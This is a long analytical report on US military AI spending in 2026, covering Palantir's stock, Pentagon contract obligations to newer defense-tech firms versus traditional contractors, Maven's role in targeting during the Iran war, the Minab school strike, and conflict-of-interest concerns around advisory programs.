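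But the result depends a lot on the dates. The table combines these prices with the online price history *Palantir Technologies (PLTR)* and two reports from November. Figures marked "about" are calculated or rounded.

| Date | Palantir share price | Compared with 27 February |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | About $178 | 30% higher |
| 27 February 2026 | $137.19 | – |
| End of July | About $123 | 10% lower |
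| 21 August | $179.94 | 31% higher |
| 27 October | About $199 | 45% higher |
| 5 November | $155.26 | 13% higher |
| November low | About $140 | 2% higher |

Palantir's shares had lost almost a quarter of their value in the two months before the war, so Heffernan's comparison starts from a low point. The gain from the end of 2025 to 27 October was about 12%.

The timing doesn't fit a war boom either. The shares rose 6.6% in March, during the air campaign, and fell 4.9% in April. At the end of July, after five months of war and ceasefires, they were cheaper than before the first strike. The whole gain came after that, mostly in August, when Palantir reported that its total revenue had grown 93% in a year.

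Within days of Heffernan's article, the shares lost about 70% of their gain since February, based on the 5 November price in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Palantir (PLTR) Drops Nearly 7%, Erasing About $25 Billion in a Day* (2026). They fell to around $140 in November before starting to recover, according to the German report *Palantir-Aktie* (2026). On 1 December they were still down for the year, according to Jadeja (2026) in *If Palantir Maintains Its Growth, Here's What Its Stock Could Be Worth*. That means they were below about $178, and less than 30% above their prewar price.

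Palantir's share price would not measure how much money the company has received, even if the price had not fallen. When someone buys a share on the stock exchange, the payment goes to the previous owner, not to Palantir. The price depends on the profits that buyers expect Palantir to earn from all its customers over many years, and on how much they value those future profits today.

Palantir's shares were worth $328 billion on 27 February, so a 44.9% rise added about $147 billion. That is more than the roughly $133 billion the Pentagon requested for all AI, drones and drone defenses in 2027, and about 150 times what federal agencies obligated to Palantir in fiscal 2025.

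Investors were probably paying mostly for business that had little to do with the military. Lange (2026), in *Palantir Went From Defense Contractor to AI Powerhouse*, links the company's growth to corporate customers, and its sales to American businesses now exceed its sales to the US government. Palantir's share price fell in November in the same week that the company reported revenue growth of 96%, faster than in the previous quarter. Investors had presumably hoped for even more or become less willing to pay such a high price for growth. Nvidia is an even weaker guide to defense spending, since it earns most of its money from companies building commercial data centers.

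A falling share price doesn't show that a company has lost orders, either. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Lockheed Martin had a record $194 billion in expected orders and that RTX had ended 2025 with a defense backlog of $107 billion. A contractor's shares can fall while its orders grow if investors expect smaller profits or fear that the profits won't be passed on to them. The Senate Armed Services Committee's bill to stop defense contractors from paying dividends or buying back shares could well have caused that fear, though nobody has shown how much of the decline it explains.

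Heffernan's comparison also leaves out Lockheed Martin and RTX, the two companies with the most to gain from replacing the missiles used against Iran. It can test only one of the suppliers he names, Palantir, because OpenAI and Anduril have no publicly traded shares and SpaceX's began trading in June. The prices show only that investors valued Palantir more highly in late October than in late February, and that the gain was much smaller a month later.

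### What the Pentagon committed

The Pentagon's obligations are a much better measure. The Ronald Reagan Institute's *NSIB Report Card* (2026), a yearly assessment of the companies, laboratories and investors behind new military technology, compares the amount the Pentagon obligated to 15 "major defense tech companies" with its total obligations.

Three of the 15 build rockets or satellites: SpaceX, Astranis and Sierra Space. Anduril, Castelion, Saronic, Skydio and Shield AI make drones, boats or missiles, while Palantir, Applied Intuition, Scale AI, Dataminr and Vannevar Labs mainly sell software or data. Hadrian makes machine parts and Cerebras makes chips, so not all 15 are strictly AI companies. OpenAI is not on the list, and neither are Neros, Perennial Autonomy and AeroVironment, which also sell attack drones to the Pentagon.

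| Pentagon obligations | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 15 companies | $1.8 billion | $3.7 billion | $4.3 billion |
| All contractors | $472.2 billion | $456.9 billion | $506.2 billion |
| Share of the 15 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.8% |

These companies' share has doubled in two years but is still below 1%. SpaceX, Palantir and Anduril received 84% of the group's money in 2025, or about $3.6 billion, and the other 12 received roughly $700 million. The records support one part of Heffernan's claim, that most of what the Pentagon spends on newer companies goes to a few of the ones he has in mind.

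The best recent figures for the traditional contractors come from *Keeping Score on Procurement Reform* (Hart, 2026), which analyzed federal spending records from 2012 to 2025. It found that the five largest contractors consistently took a third of the money. The top five took a fifth during the Second World War.

Hart works for Palantir and wants the Pentagon to buy more commercial products, which Palantir sells. But independent figures from Fortune give almost the same share. Between 2020 and 2024, Lockheed Martin, RTX, Boeing, General Dynamics and Northrop Grumman received $771 billion of about $2.4 trillion in military contracts, or 32%.

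If the five took a third of the Reagan Institute's total, the money in fiscal 2025 divides up like this:

| Recipient | Calculation | Obligations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five traditional contractors | $506.2 billion ÷ 3 | About $169 billion | 33% |
| SpaceX, Palantir and Anduril | $4.3 billion × 84% | About $3.6 billion | 0.7% |
| The other 12 newer companies | $4.3 billion − $3.6 billion | About $0.7 billion | 0.1% |
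| Everyone else | The remainder | About $333 billion | 66% |

The five traditional contractors received about 47 times as much as SpaceX, Palantir and Anduril combined. The 15 companies' share of the Pentagon's total is between 0.8% and 0.9%, whether that total is the $490 billion Hart uses or the $521 billion in Bloomberg Government's *Defense Contracts’ 9% Rise in FY25 Fueled New Government Record* (2026).

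Hoff, the Reagan Institute's policy director, writes in *America Can’t Win Tomorrow’s Wars with Yesterday’s Defense Budget* that over 99% of contract dollars go to a small number of large incumbents. The institute's own chart doesn't support that. Its 99% includes every contractor outside the institute's group of 15 newer firms, from Lockheed Martin to engineering consultants and small suppliers. As the last row of the table shows, two-thirds of the money goes to companies that are neither among the five giants nor among those 15.

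The institute has a stake in the argument too, because a low figure supports its case that the Pentagon should spend more on newer companies. People from Palantir and Anduril sit on its advisory board, alongside people from Boeing and Huntington Ingalls. Even so, a separate count produced the same total. Federal obligations to national security companies with venture capital or private equity backing rose 22% to $4.3 billion in fiscal 2025, according to Defense Daily's *Federal Spending On Venture And Private Equity-Backed Companies Increased In FY ‘25* (2026). The match is a coincidence, because the second count covers a different group of companies and includes civilian agencies.

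### Could the records be missing most of it?

Public records may miss classified contracts and work that these companies do for other contractors. Company revenue should include both, so it gives a rough upper limit. In 2025, SpaceX and xAI earned about $3.7 billion from all federal agencies, including NASA. Anduril's revenue from all its customers was about $2 billion. Palantir earned a little under $2 billion from US agencies, including civilian ones, judging by its quarterly figures. The total is at most about $7.7 billion, or 1.5% of the Pentagon's contract total. The true share must be lower, since some of the money came from civilian agencies and foreign buyers. Classified contracts could perhaps double the Reagan Institute's figure for the three companies, but it would still be a small part of the defense budget.

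The claim has almost no support in OpenAI's case, less than for any other supplier Heffernan names. The Pentagon's only publicly known obligation to OpenAI is the $2 million at the start of their 2025 agreement, about 0.0004% of a year's contract spending. The price of their later agreement for classified networks is not public.

A fairer objection is that much of the total was not open to new companies, because it pays for aircraft maintenance, renewals and ships already under construction. Hart estimates that only about 20% of contract dollars in a given year, or about $100 billion in 2025, are available for new purchases. If all the money the 15 companies received had come from that $100 billion, their share would be 4%.

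Pentagon obligations rose by $49.3 billion between 2024 and 2025, and the 15 companies got about $0.6 billion of the increase, or 1.2%. Over the two years from 2023, they got $2.5 billion of a $34 billion increase, or about 7%. The newer companies are gaining ground, but almost all of the increase in the most recent year went to others. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Spending Surge in Fiscal 2025 Set Contracting Record* (2026) similarly found that the largest companies had become more dominant in the defense market.

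### The war year

Fiscal 2025 ended five months before the war, so Heffernan could reply that these records are out of date. Complete figures for fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September, should appear around January 2027, after the usual delay.

The orders recorded so far show that Palantir's business has grown. Voidly's *PALANTIR USG INC*, a copy of a federal spending record, lists $270.1 million in obligations for Maven, with an entry dated 24 March 2026. Other records from Voidly and HigherGov show $68.9 million for an Army data platform and $62.7 million for Navy licenses. Voidly also lists $45.2 million for software to track the Pentagon's finances. The four orders total $447 million, nearly half of what all federal agencies obligated to Palantir in fiscal 2025, which the procurement site SamSearch puts at about $970.5 million. The 2026 total had passed $1 billion by the time SamSearch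 wrote.

SpaceX will probably show the largest increase, because the Space Force gave it three awards worth about $8.1 billion between May and July. The government will probably commit the money in stages, but suppose that it had obligated all $8.1 billion at once, on top of everything the 15 companies received in 2025:

$4.3 billion + $8.1 billion = $12.4 billion

$12.4 billion ÷ $506.2 billion = 2.4%

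This assumes that the Pentagon's total did not grow, so it probably overstates the share. Other newer companies will have grown too, so the real figure could be higher. The share would still have to rise enormously to approach the traditional contractors' third.

Brookings found that the combined ceiling, or potential value, of the Pentagon's AI contracts rose from $269 million in 2022 to $4.3 billion in 2024 and $90.7 billion in 2026. Most of the $90.7 billion is permission to order things later, though someone following the announcements could reasonably think the money had already moved to AI companies. The number of contracts only doubled between 2024 and 2026, from 657 to 1,319. The ceilings indicate where the Pentagon has made it easy to spend money, which may matter a great deal in a few years.

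### Who would gain from the 2027 request?

The traditional contractors would also benefit from the budget request. The Project On Government Oversight's investigation *$1.5 Trillion Pentagon Budget Benefits Top Contractors* examined the Pentagon's list of major weapons programs and found 24 whose annual funding would at least double. It names six companies as the main beneficiaries: Lockheed Martin, Huntington Ingalls, RTX, General Dynamics, Boeing and Northrop Grumman.

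Of 87 programs on the list that already have funding, 62 would get more money and 25 would get less. Their combined budget would grow by 63%, faster than the Pentagon's budget as a whole. The largest percentage increase is for the "Trump-class" battleship, which Huntington Ingalls expects to help build. Its budget would rise by 1,276%, or about $1.7 billion. The next three are Lockheed Martin missile programs:

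| Program | Requested increase |
|---|---|
| Typhon, a ground-based missile launcher | 953% |
| THAAD, which intercepts ballistic missiles | 842% |
| PAC-3, the interceptor for Patriot batteries | 748% |

These three alone would get $26 billion more than in 2026. The increase is about six times what the Pentagon obligated to all 15 newer companies in fiscal 2025. In all, 22 programs led by Lockheed Martin would grow, including the F-35 fighter, whose funding would rise from $13.2 billion to $21.4 billion.

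POGO is right about the programs it counted, but they are only part of the request. If the battleship has the largest percentage increase on POGO's list, the list can't include DAWG, the Pentagon's office for autonomous systems, whose budget would rise more than 240-fold. The AI Arsenal wouldn't be on the list either, because it is a new computing program rather than a weapon. Those two requests total about $100 billion. A lot of that would pay for warehouses, drone defenses and data centers, but newer companies would have had a real chance of winning much of the money. The administration therefore proposed big increases for both groups.

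The two groups had unequal chances of getting the money. POGO quotes Matt Vallone, an analyst at the consulting firm Renaissance Strategic Advisors, who predicted in March that a request this large would be cut heavily, and that the cuts would "play to the advantage of traditional defense suppliers". Vallone argued that these suppliers already have factories running, employ voters in many districts and know the lawmakers.

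That forecast has held up well so far. The Senate appropriators' November draft moved $40.6 billion for multiyear missile contracts into the regular budget but only $3 billion for DAWG, which favors Lockheed Martin and RTX. Another, less political explanation is that the war had used up missiles the military needed to replace, while nobody had shown that DAWG could spend $54.6 billion well.

The watchdog group's Center for Defense Information opposes larger defense budgets without more oversight, so the group is not neutral in this debate. Its count is easy to check against the Pentagon's list. The count covers a request that Congress has not approved, so it is better evidence of who stands to gain than of who has been paid.

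### The investors' money

Heffernan's claim looks strongest for private investment. Defense startups raised $14.6 billion in the first five months of 2026, according to Tech Times' *Defense Tech Funding Smashes Records* (2026), which cites the company database Crunchbase. They raised $9.6 billion in all of 2025, then a record, and $1.6 billion in 2020.

Anduril accounted for about a third of the 2026 total. In May it raised $5 billion from investors led by the venture capital firms Thrive Capital and Andreessen Horowitz. That deal was larger than the Pentagon's fiscal 2025 obligations to all 15 of the Reagan Institute's companies.

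In the deal, investors paid $5 billion for part of Anduril, at a price that valued the whole company at $61 billion, twice its valuation less than a year before. If the $61 billion includes the new cash, as such figures usually do, they bought about 8% of the company. The valuation was roughly 30 times Anduril's 2025 revenue, which makes sense only if investors expect sales to grow enormously.

This money reaches the company, unlike the rise in Palantir's share price. Anduril can use it to build its drone factory in Ohio before the orders come in. SpaceX also received the roughly $75 billion from its June share sale, but it will probably spend far more of that on rockets and commercial data centers than on military work.

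Totals for private investment depend heavily on which companies count as defense companies. Hoff gives $56 billion in venture capital for 2025, almost six times Crunchbase's figure for the same year. Hoff's total appears to cover a much wider range of businesses, including space and advanced manufacturing. Both sources show investment growing quickly, and both totals are more than twice the $4.3 billion the Pentagon committed to the 15 companies in fiscal 2025.

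All of this money comes from investment funds rather than the government, but it shows that many wealthy investors expect the Pentagon to become a much bigger customer. The Reagan Institute notes that SpaceX, Palantir and Anduril are together worth more than the five largest traditional contractors but receive 0.7% of Pentagon obligations.

In the book *Valley of Death*, which Reason reviewed in October, the journalist Sharon Weinberger argues that Pentagon contracts once went to corporations that specialized in weapons and now go to billionaires whose companies sell to both consumers and the government. That is badly wrong for the contract budget as a whole, but more accurate for the startups. Clayton Williams, a venture capitalist, told Weinberger that the drone companies he had invested in five years earlier were trying to sell delivery drones to Walmart. Now, he said, 90% of their revenue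 comes from the military.

That dependence makes the gap between investment and orders risky. Lackey, whose firm sells planning software to the military, says that investors expect a return and that most of these companies need government contracts to provide it. Hoff warns that if the orders don't come, investors will put their money elsewhere and the companies will turn to commercial customers. Palantir and SpaceX could do that easily because they already earn more from businesses and consumers than from the Pentagon, but it would be much harder for a startup that has just built a factory for attack drones.

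## Did the war cause the spending, and did it show that the systems work?

The war did not cause most of the spending. President Trump chose the $1.5 trillion total seven weeks before the first strikes on Iran, and the Pentagon had already signed its main agreements for planning software and language models. The war did speed up the use of AI, especially Maven, and officials now cite the campaign as evidence that the software works. Their figures show that staffs used the software heavily and planned quickly, but provide little evidence of how often it was right.

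### What the Pentagon had decided before the war

Most of the programs in the 2027 request have a history that goes back at least a year:

- **2023:** The Pentagon starts the Replicator drone program.
- **May 2024:** It signs the first contract for the Maven Smart System.
- **May 2025:** It raises that contract's ceiling because it expects more demand.
- **June–July 2025:** It arranges to buy four families of language models, and the Army signs its enterprise agreement with Palantir.
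- **Summer 2025:** It requests $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy in 2026, and Congress passes the reconciliation law that pays for the Drone Dominance competitions.
- **December 2025:** It opens GenAI.mil.
- **January 2026:** Trump calls for a $1.5 trillion budget, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announces an "AI-first" strategy.
- **February 2026:** The first Drone Dominance competition begins.

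Trump cited "dangerous times" in January, and he also justified the $1.5 trillion total with income from tariffs, without which he "would stay at the $1 Trillion Dollar number", according to DefenseScoop's *Trump calls for $1.5T in defense spending in 2027*. Steve Ellis of the watchdog group Taxpayers for Common Sense said the math didn't add up, because Trump had also promised the tariff money for deficit reduction, $2,000 checks and help for farmers. Horowitz and Kahn wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that many defense experts had wanted a larger budget for years, mainly to deter China.

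An early date doesn't rule out Iran as a motive. The United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, so officials could have had another war in mind when they discussed the budget in January. But Trump didn't mention Iran in the passages that DefenseScoop quotes.

### What it decided afterwards

The next table lists the main decisions since the war began, with the reason or purpose that officials gave.

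| Date in 2026 | Decision | Reason or purpose given | Does it cite the Iran war? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Make Maven a program of record | Stable funding, and the command and control to "fight and win wars" | Not in the published passages |
| 13 March | Army agreement with Anduril | Tests and a visit to Ukraine, for the first order | No |
| April | Budget request for 2027 | Threats in several regions; lessons from recent conflicts, for cheap drones | Not by name |
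| Late May | SpaceX data and aircraft-tracking satellites | Connecting weapons and finding aircraft from orbit | No |
| 24 June | Supplemental request | Costs of the war and more munitions | Yes |
| 29 June | One manager for drones | Adversaries build millions of uncrewed systems a year | No |
| 4 August | "Funding Palantir" memo | Delays in making munitions | No |
| 30 September | Plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command | Ukraine | No |
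| November | Senate appropriators' draft | Military operations in 2026, among other threats | Yes |

Ukraine seems to have influenced the drone decisions more than Iran did. The Maven order is harder to judge because Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg signed it in the second week of the war. Katrina Manson, who interviewed more than 200 people for a book on Project Maven, told DefenseScoop that the order covered "things that were already happening", though the administration clearly wanted to go faster. Virginia Burger of the Project On Government Oversight had also expected the order, as the Pentagon kept raising the contract's value and giving Maven to more commands.

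The total was fixed in January, but the Pentagon sent Congress the details in April, so officials could have moved money toward AI in March. No public document shows that they did, and large items such as the $46 billion AI Arsenal usually take longer than a few weeks to plan. But the Pentagon has published so little about the AI Arsenal that it's hard to be sure.

### What the war sped up, and what it took money from

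The clearest change was in Maven. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, linked the doubling of its users since January directly to the war, according to Harper. Some of that growth would have come anyway, since the Pentagon had raised the contract's ceiling in 2025 to prepare for more users. The war probably also explains much of the $782 million in drones, boats and counter-drone equipment that went to Central Command in 2026.

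Officials have also used the war to argue for more computing. Breaking Defense quoted Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, as saying his biggest fear was no longer the adversary but "can we keep up?" Mazol called the AI Arsenal one of the department's main goals in Congress, because the Pentagon can't train models on secret data in commercial data centers.

The war's language-model use alone doesn't come close to justifying $46 billion. At its peak, the military processed about 20 billion tokens in a day. Suppose that every day is that busy and secure processing costs $50 per million tokens, or $1 million a day:

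$1 million × 365 = $365 million a year

That is less than 1% of the AI Arsenal request. The Pentagon could still need far more, because training models takes much more computing than running them and use is growing quickly. But it would have to justify that need with its own forecasts.

The war also took money from Navy training and flying, and Congress had not replaced that money by 7 December. In Congress, the war helped missile funding more than AI funding. Senate appropriators saved nearly all of the requested missile contracts but little of the money for DAWG.

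The war may even have reduced the AI programs' future funding. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Trump and Vice President JD Vance have both acknowledged that the war probably contributed to the Republicans' midterm defeats. Most of the AI and drone money depended on a reconciliation bill, and those defeats left it with almost no chance of passing. However, the bill was already in trouble and might have failed without the war.

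### What the usage figures measure

Four figures come up repeatedly when officials describe how well AI performed:

| Figure | Who reported it | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 targets in 38 days | Stanley and others | Pace of strikes | Whether they were the right targets |
| About 20 billion tokens on the busiest day | A Pentagon spokesperson | Text that models read and wrote | Whether the output was correct or useful |
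| More than 100,000 Maven users | Mazol | Adoption | What the users do with it |
| About 33 apps in two weeks | Ryan Samuelson, Transportation Command | Speed of development | Whether the apps made mistakes |

During the war, Maven's unclassified use rose 38% and its classified use 89%, month to month, while peak daily token use rose 4,425%. The token count is the least informative of these figures. A program that rereads the same 100-page report every hour processes 24 times as many tokens as one that reads it once a day, and its users may learn nothing more. Much of the jump in tokens probably came from automated tools working through documents, since it is too large to have come from new users alone.

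*Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo around the world, put data specialists on the floor of its operations center for the first time. Officers brought them problems, and the specialists had 24 hours to build a first working version of an app in Maven. One app searched State Department cables for news that could affect the command, such as a country closing its airspace to US planes. Another summarized the past day's flights, cargo and delays for the commander in about 15 seconds. Samuelson, the command's chief data and AI officer, said four or five people used to spend hours on the same summary.

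Samuelson did compare the cable tool with the old method, and saving several people hours of work every day is useful, but the comparison covered only time. If the tool missed one notice that a country had closed its airspace, the mistake could waste more time than the tool had saved. Staff still use some of the prototypes, which is modest evidence that they found them reliable.

### Did AI make the pace possible?

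Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, made the main argument for the software in March. He said AI tools turned work that had taken "hours and sometimes even days into seconds", according to the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), and that people would always make the final decision to shoot. Two people who knew how the military used Maven told the Post that its speed had reduced Iran's ability to strike back.

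Scarlet Dragon, a series of prewar tests that began in 2020, supports the claim about speed. According to Vision of Humanity, a site run by the Institute for Economics and Peace, 20 soldiers using Maven in the tests handled a targeting workload that had occupied about 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This suggests that a military without AI can also plan strikes quickly if it has enough staff, so the software's main benefit may be that far fewer people are needed.

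The exercise led to a goal of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. Vision of Humanity says Cooper's remark seemingly confirms that the military reached it, but the strike figures don't show that. US forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or 42 an hour, and averaged 14 an hour over the whole campaign. Each strike involves several decisions, but probably not the 70 or so needed to reach 1,000 an hour at that average rate.

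The pace also fell as the war went on:

| Period | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| First day | About 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Days 2–12 | About 4,500 | 410 |
| Days 13–38 | About 7,500 | 290 |

Maven didn't slow down, so something else must have limited the pace, such as the number of aircraft and missiles or the supply of targets worth hitting. In July, Cooper reportedly told the White House that the target list "had been mostly exhausted".

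Much of the target list was also older than the software. The United States had planned for a war with Iran for decades, and analysts had already listed thousands of sites. About 9,000 of the 13,000 targets were not "dynamic", so planners could select them in advance. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that current military AI mainly helps with unknown or moving targets. If so, AI made the greatest difference to the other 4,000. Maven still helped with the 9,000 by ranking targets and supplying coordinates during planning.

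Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, doesn't dispute that AI increased the pace. But he told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory" and that the software doesn't address whether more strikes bring success. Iran was still attacking ships and US forces in November, which so far supports his view. AI may have helped US forces do more damage, but nobody has published an estimate of how much more.

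### What a fair test would compare

The best public accuracy figures are from before the war. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times cites. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%.

These figures don't establish how well Maven worked in Iran, because they are at least two years old and cover only one of its tasks, recognizing objects in images. A program that is wrong more often can still be useful if it searches a hundred times as many images and a person checks what it finds.

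A fair test would give the same images, reports and amount of time to three groups: analysts without Maven, Maven alone, and analysts using Maven. The testers would count how many real targets each group found and how many civilian sites it wrongly marked as military. They would also plant errors in Maven's suggestions to see how often the analysts catch them, because people tend to accept what a machine recommends (automation bias). Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House worries that approval could become "a mere formality", as quoted by Klare. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September had the same concern, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

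The Pentagon could also learn from the war by checking a random sample of the 13,000 strikes. For each, it could record whether Maven or a person first proposed the target, whether the target was what planners thought it was, and whether the strike achieved its purpose. It would have to compare fixed targets only with other fixed targets, because moving ones are harder to hit regardless of how they are found.

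Error rates matter more as the pace of strikes rises. If 1% of 13,000 targets were misidentified, US forces struck 130 wrong places. If AI let them strike twice as many targets, the error rate would have to halve to keep the number of mistakes the same. The Pentagon hasn't published an error rate, and it declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples of what Maven had produced in the war.

### The school in Minab

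The best-documented strike went badly wrong. Around 10:45 a.m. on 28 February, about an hour after the bombing began, at least one US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Most counts put the death toll above 170, though O'Connor gives 156, including 120 children.

The school building had once been part of an Iranian naval base. Satellite images examined by the Post show a wall separating it from the base since 2015 and a separate entrance by early 2016. Google Earth showed a play area from 2017. The school also had a website.

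The US target database still listed the building as military. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and wrote a note in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool wasn't connected to the official database, so the note never reached commanders. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that officials reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on people typing in changes. Its replacement, the MARS system that Palantir has challenged, is years behind schedule.

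Old data was only part of the failure. The platform staff use to develop targets had built-in alerts about outdated intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Two sources told CNN's Cohen in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed such warnings for "expediency" as they hurried to provide targets for the start of the war. If those sources are right, better software alone wouldn't have prevented the strike, because the military's existing software had already flagged the problem.

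It is still unclear whether AI contributed to the error. Officials told The New York Times in March that people were to blame and that new technology was unlikely to have been the cause. Albergotti's sources agreed, and argued that AI might have prevented the error by comparing old and new satellite images or finding the school online. But Klare writes that, according to Central Command's preliminary assessment, the site had ended up on an AI-generated target list without enough human supervision. The Post's sources didn't know whether the school was among the hundreds of sites that planners added in the weeks before the war.

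These accounts can fit together. People probably made the original mistake by leaving a false entry in the database. Maven may then have ranked the building and supplied its coordinates along with a thousand others, which gave reviewers less time for each. In that case the AI's speed made an old error more likely to get through, though the AI didn't itself mistake a school for a base. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI can speed up errors that come from false assumptions. He thinks the biggest risk lies in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards".

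Central Command had fewer people for such checks, as its team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten to one, according to *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026).

The Pentagon's investigation could settle much of this. A general from outside Central Command submitted findings in April, but Central Command kept the report. By early July the Pentagon had not asked the Defense Intelligence Agency for the detailed review that normally follows a major strike. One US official told Cohen that the investigation was meant to replace that review, and that the failures took time to examine because they went back years. Another source said the Pentagon was "in damage control". In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon planned to withhold the findings until after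 the midterms. They were still unpublished on 26 November, more than three weeks after the vote.

### The lessons official bodies drew

When the Senate Appropriations Committee explained its November draft, it praised the troops and their most advanced weapons, then listed the weaknesses that the year's military operations had exposed. The first was thin stocks of munitions, followed by the limited capacity of arms factories, the slow buying of new technology, and the slow use of battlefield lessons in training.

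The committee's third lesson supports spending more on drones and software, and companies such as Anduril and Palantir could fairly cite it. But the first two lessons favor missile and interceptor makers, and the draft's funding follows the same order.

Stanley reached a similar conclusion from the software side. He said in September that the military was "really good" at using AI for tactical tasks but not at connecting its supply chains, and asked whether it could sustain a pace of 13,000 strikes in 38 days for months or years. Faster planning makes this worse. If software lets staffs plan twice as many strikes a day, and US forces carry them all out, the same stock of missiles lasts half as long.

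## Who decides what is bought, and who checks them?

A small group of political appointees makes the largest decisions about military AI, with advice from executives whose companies sell to the Pentagon. Congress, auditors, weapons testers and the courts can each check some of these decisions. But they see less when the Pentagon uses faster contracting methods or pays from large accounts with few published details.

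| Official | Role in AI purchases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pete Hegseth, defense secretary | Sets policy for the department | Ordered "any lawful use" terms in AI contracts |
| Steve Feinberg, deputy secretary | Directs money and programs | Made Maven a program of record |
| Emil Michael, undersecretary for research and engineering | Leads on technology | Negotiated with Anthropic |
| Cameron Stanley, chief digital and AI officer | Heads the Pentagon's AI office | Oversees Maven's program office |
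| Owen West, manager for uncrewed systems | Buys smaller drones, boats and drone defenses | Supplied Central Command during the war |

A contracting officer, usually in one of the services, has to sign each contract. But when a memo from the deputy secretary names both a supplier and a sum, as the "Funding Palantir" memo did, the officer is in a weak position to ask whether another company could do the work.

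Feinberg deals with suppliers most directly. He co-founded and ran a private equity firm that invests heavily in companies with Pentagon contracts, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Breaking Defense's *Feinberg requested defense industry board members for briefing* (2026) reports that he has worked with executives on agreements to double or even quadruple production of key munitions. He also asked large firms to send their board members to the Pentagon to hear about foreign threats. In one memo he pressed companies to speed up deliveries, giving them 21 days to submit proposals and telling them to put "skin in the game", meaning their own money.

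### Project Meridian

Hegseth announced Project Meridian, a study of future warfare, on 30 September 2026. Elon Musk, Palmer Luckey and former Republican House Speaker Newt Gingrich lead it, and Michael helps run it, according to *Musk returns to Trump world for Pentagon war study* (Demarest, 2026). They have 120 days, which puts the deadline at 28 January 2027. The Pentagon plans a public presentation and a classified report.

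Hegseth said the study would examine the "capabilities we must master" and the weapons that future generations will need, rather than produce new policy documents. A list of those capabilities and weapons could easily influence budgets, including the 2028 request if the administration submits it as late as the last one.

Musk's SpaceX and Luckey's Anduril already have large Pentagon contracts. McQue and Bowman (2026) point out in *Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey's new Pentagon roles raise ethics worries* that both companies could benefit from the study's recommendations on autonomous weapons.

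Hegseth defends this by saying that the country's innovators are "a unique source of American advantage". People who build rockets and drones do know better than most officials what is feasible and what it costs. That is a good reason for the Pentagon to interview Musk and Luckey, but a weaker reason to put them in charge. Michael has said he would like to see "five more Andurils and Palantirs and SpaceXs", but the leaders of those companies have less reason to want new competitors.

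### Business Operators for National Defense

Hegseth announced Business Operators for National Defense (BOND) on 13 February 2026, two weeks before the war. The program places private-sector executives inside the Pentagon's buying process to remove delays, according to *Pentagon Recruits Business Operators for National Defense*, a note by the law firm Baker Botts. Hegseth said 72 former chief executives and other senior managers were already serving alongside the department's leaders; the Pentagon wants 250.

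Two sources told Vincent that BOND had influenced the "Funding Palantir" memo. If so, the program affects which companies get money as well as how quickly the paperwork moves.

Responsible Statecraft's *Elite corporate 'patriots' parachute into Pentagon at taxpayers' peril* argues against BOND. Its writer also co-wrote a 2024 study of an older program, which sent military officers to work at companies for a year and then asked them to suggest reforms. A fellow at SpaceX urged the government to give SpaceX more contracts, and a fellow at Enron wanted to make it easier for Enron to win them. Former fellows were more than twice as likely as the average Pentagon official to later work for a military contractor. BOND involves many more people and moves them from companies into the Pentagon. Hegseth named Microsoft and Tesla among the firms involved, but the full list wasn't public when the article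 appeared.

The article goes too far in saying there is "little doubt" that BOND will be more corrupt than the old program. Hegseth described the 72 as former executives, and someone who has left a company and sold their shares in it has little to gain from helping it. But without a list of names and holdings, nobody outside the Pentagon can tell how many of the 72 have left their companies and sold their shares.

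The Pentagon says that BOND connects industry leaders "face-to-face with their government customer" and that soldiers and taxpayers gain from a more responsive industry. Byron Callan, an analyst at Capital Alpha Partners, also thought it was good for the department to talk to company boards.

The best-documented problem involves George Kollitides, a private equity executive who runs the Pentagon's new Economic Defense Unit and to whom BOND's deputy director reports. In *The Pentagon Gave $350 Million in Contracts to a Firm Closely Tied*, Davis and Faturechi (2026) found that Alvarez & Marsal, a consulting firm with ties to Kollitides, won a $67 million deal shortly after he joined the Pentagon. The firm then won a $281 million contract, without competition, to work with his office. Kollitides left a related investment firm, Alvarez & Marsal Capital, after the reporters began looking into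 his finances.

Those ties don't prove that he influenced the awards. But the Pentagon bought the consulting work through a contracting method usually meant for experimental weapons, which let it avoid rules on disclosure and oversight.

### What the conflict-of-interest rules cover

Federal law makes it a crime for government employees to take part in a "particular matter", such as a contract, that would affect their own finances or those of a company they help run. The law also covers "special government employees", outsiders who serve for up to 130 days a year, as Elon Musk did in 2025. Musk may have broken the law while serving, according to *Special Interests over the Public Interest* (2025), a report from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office. Warren, a Democrat, is a frequent critic of Musk, and her office acknowledged that not everything the report listed was illegal.

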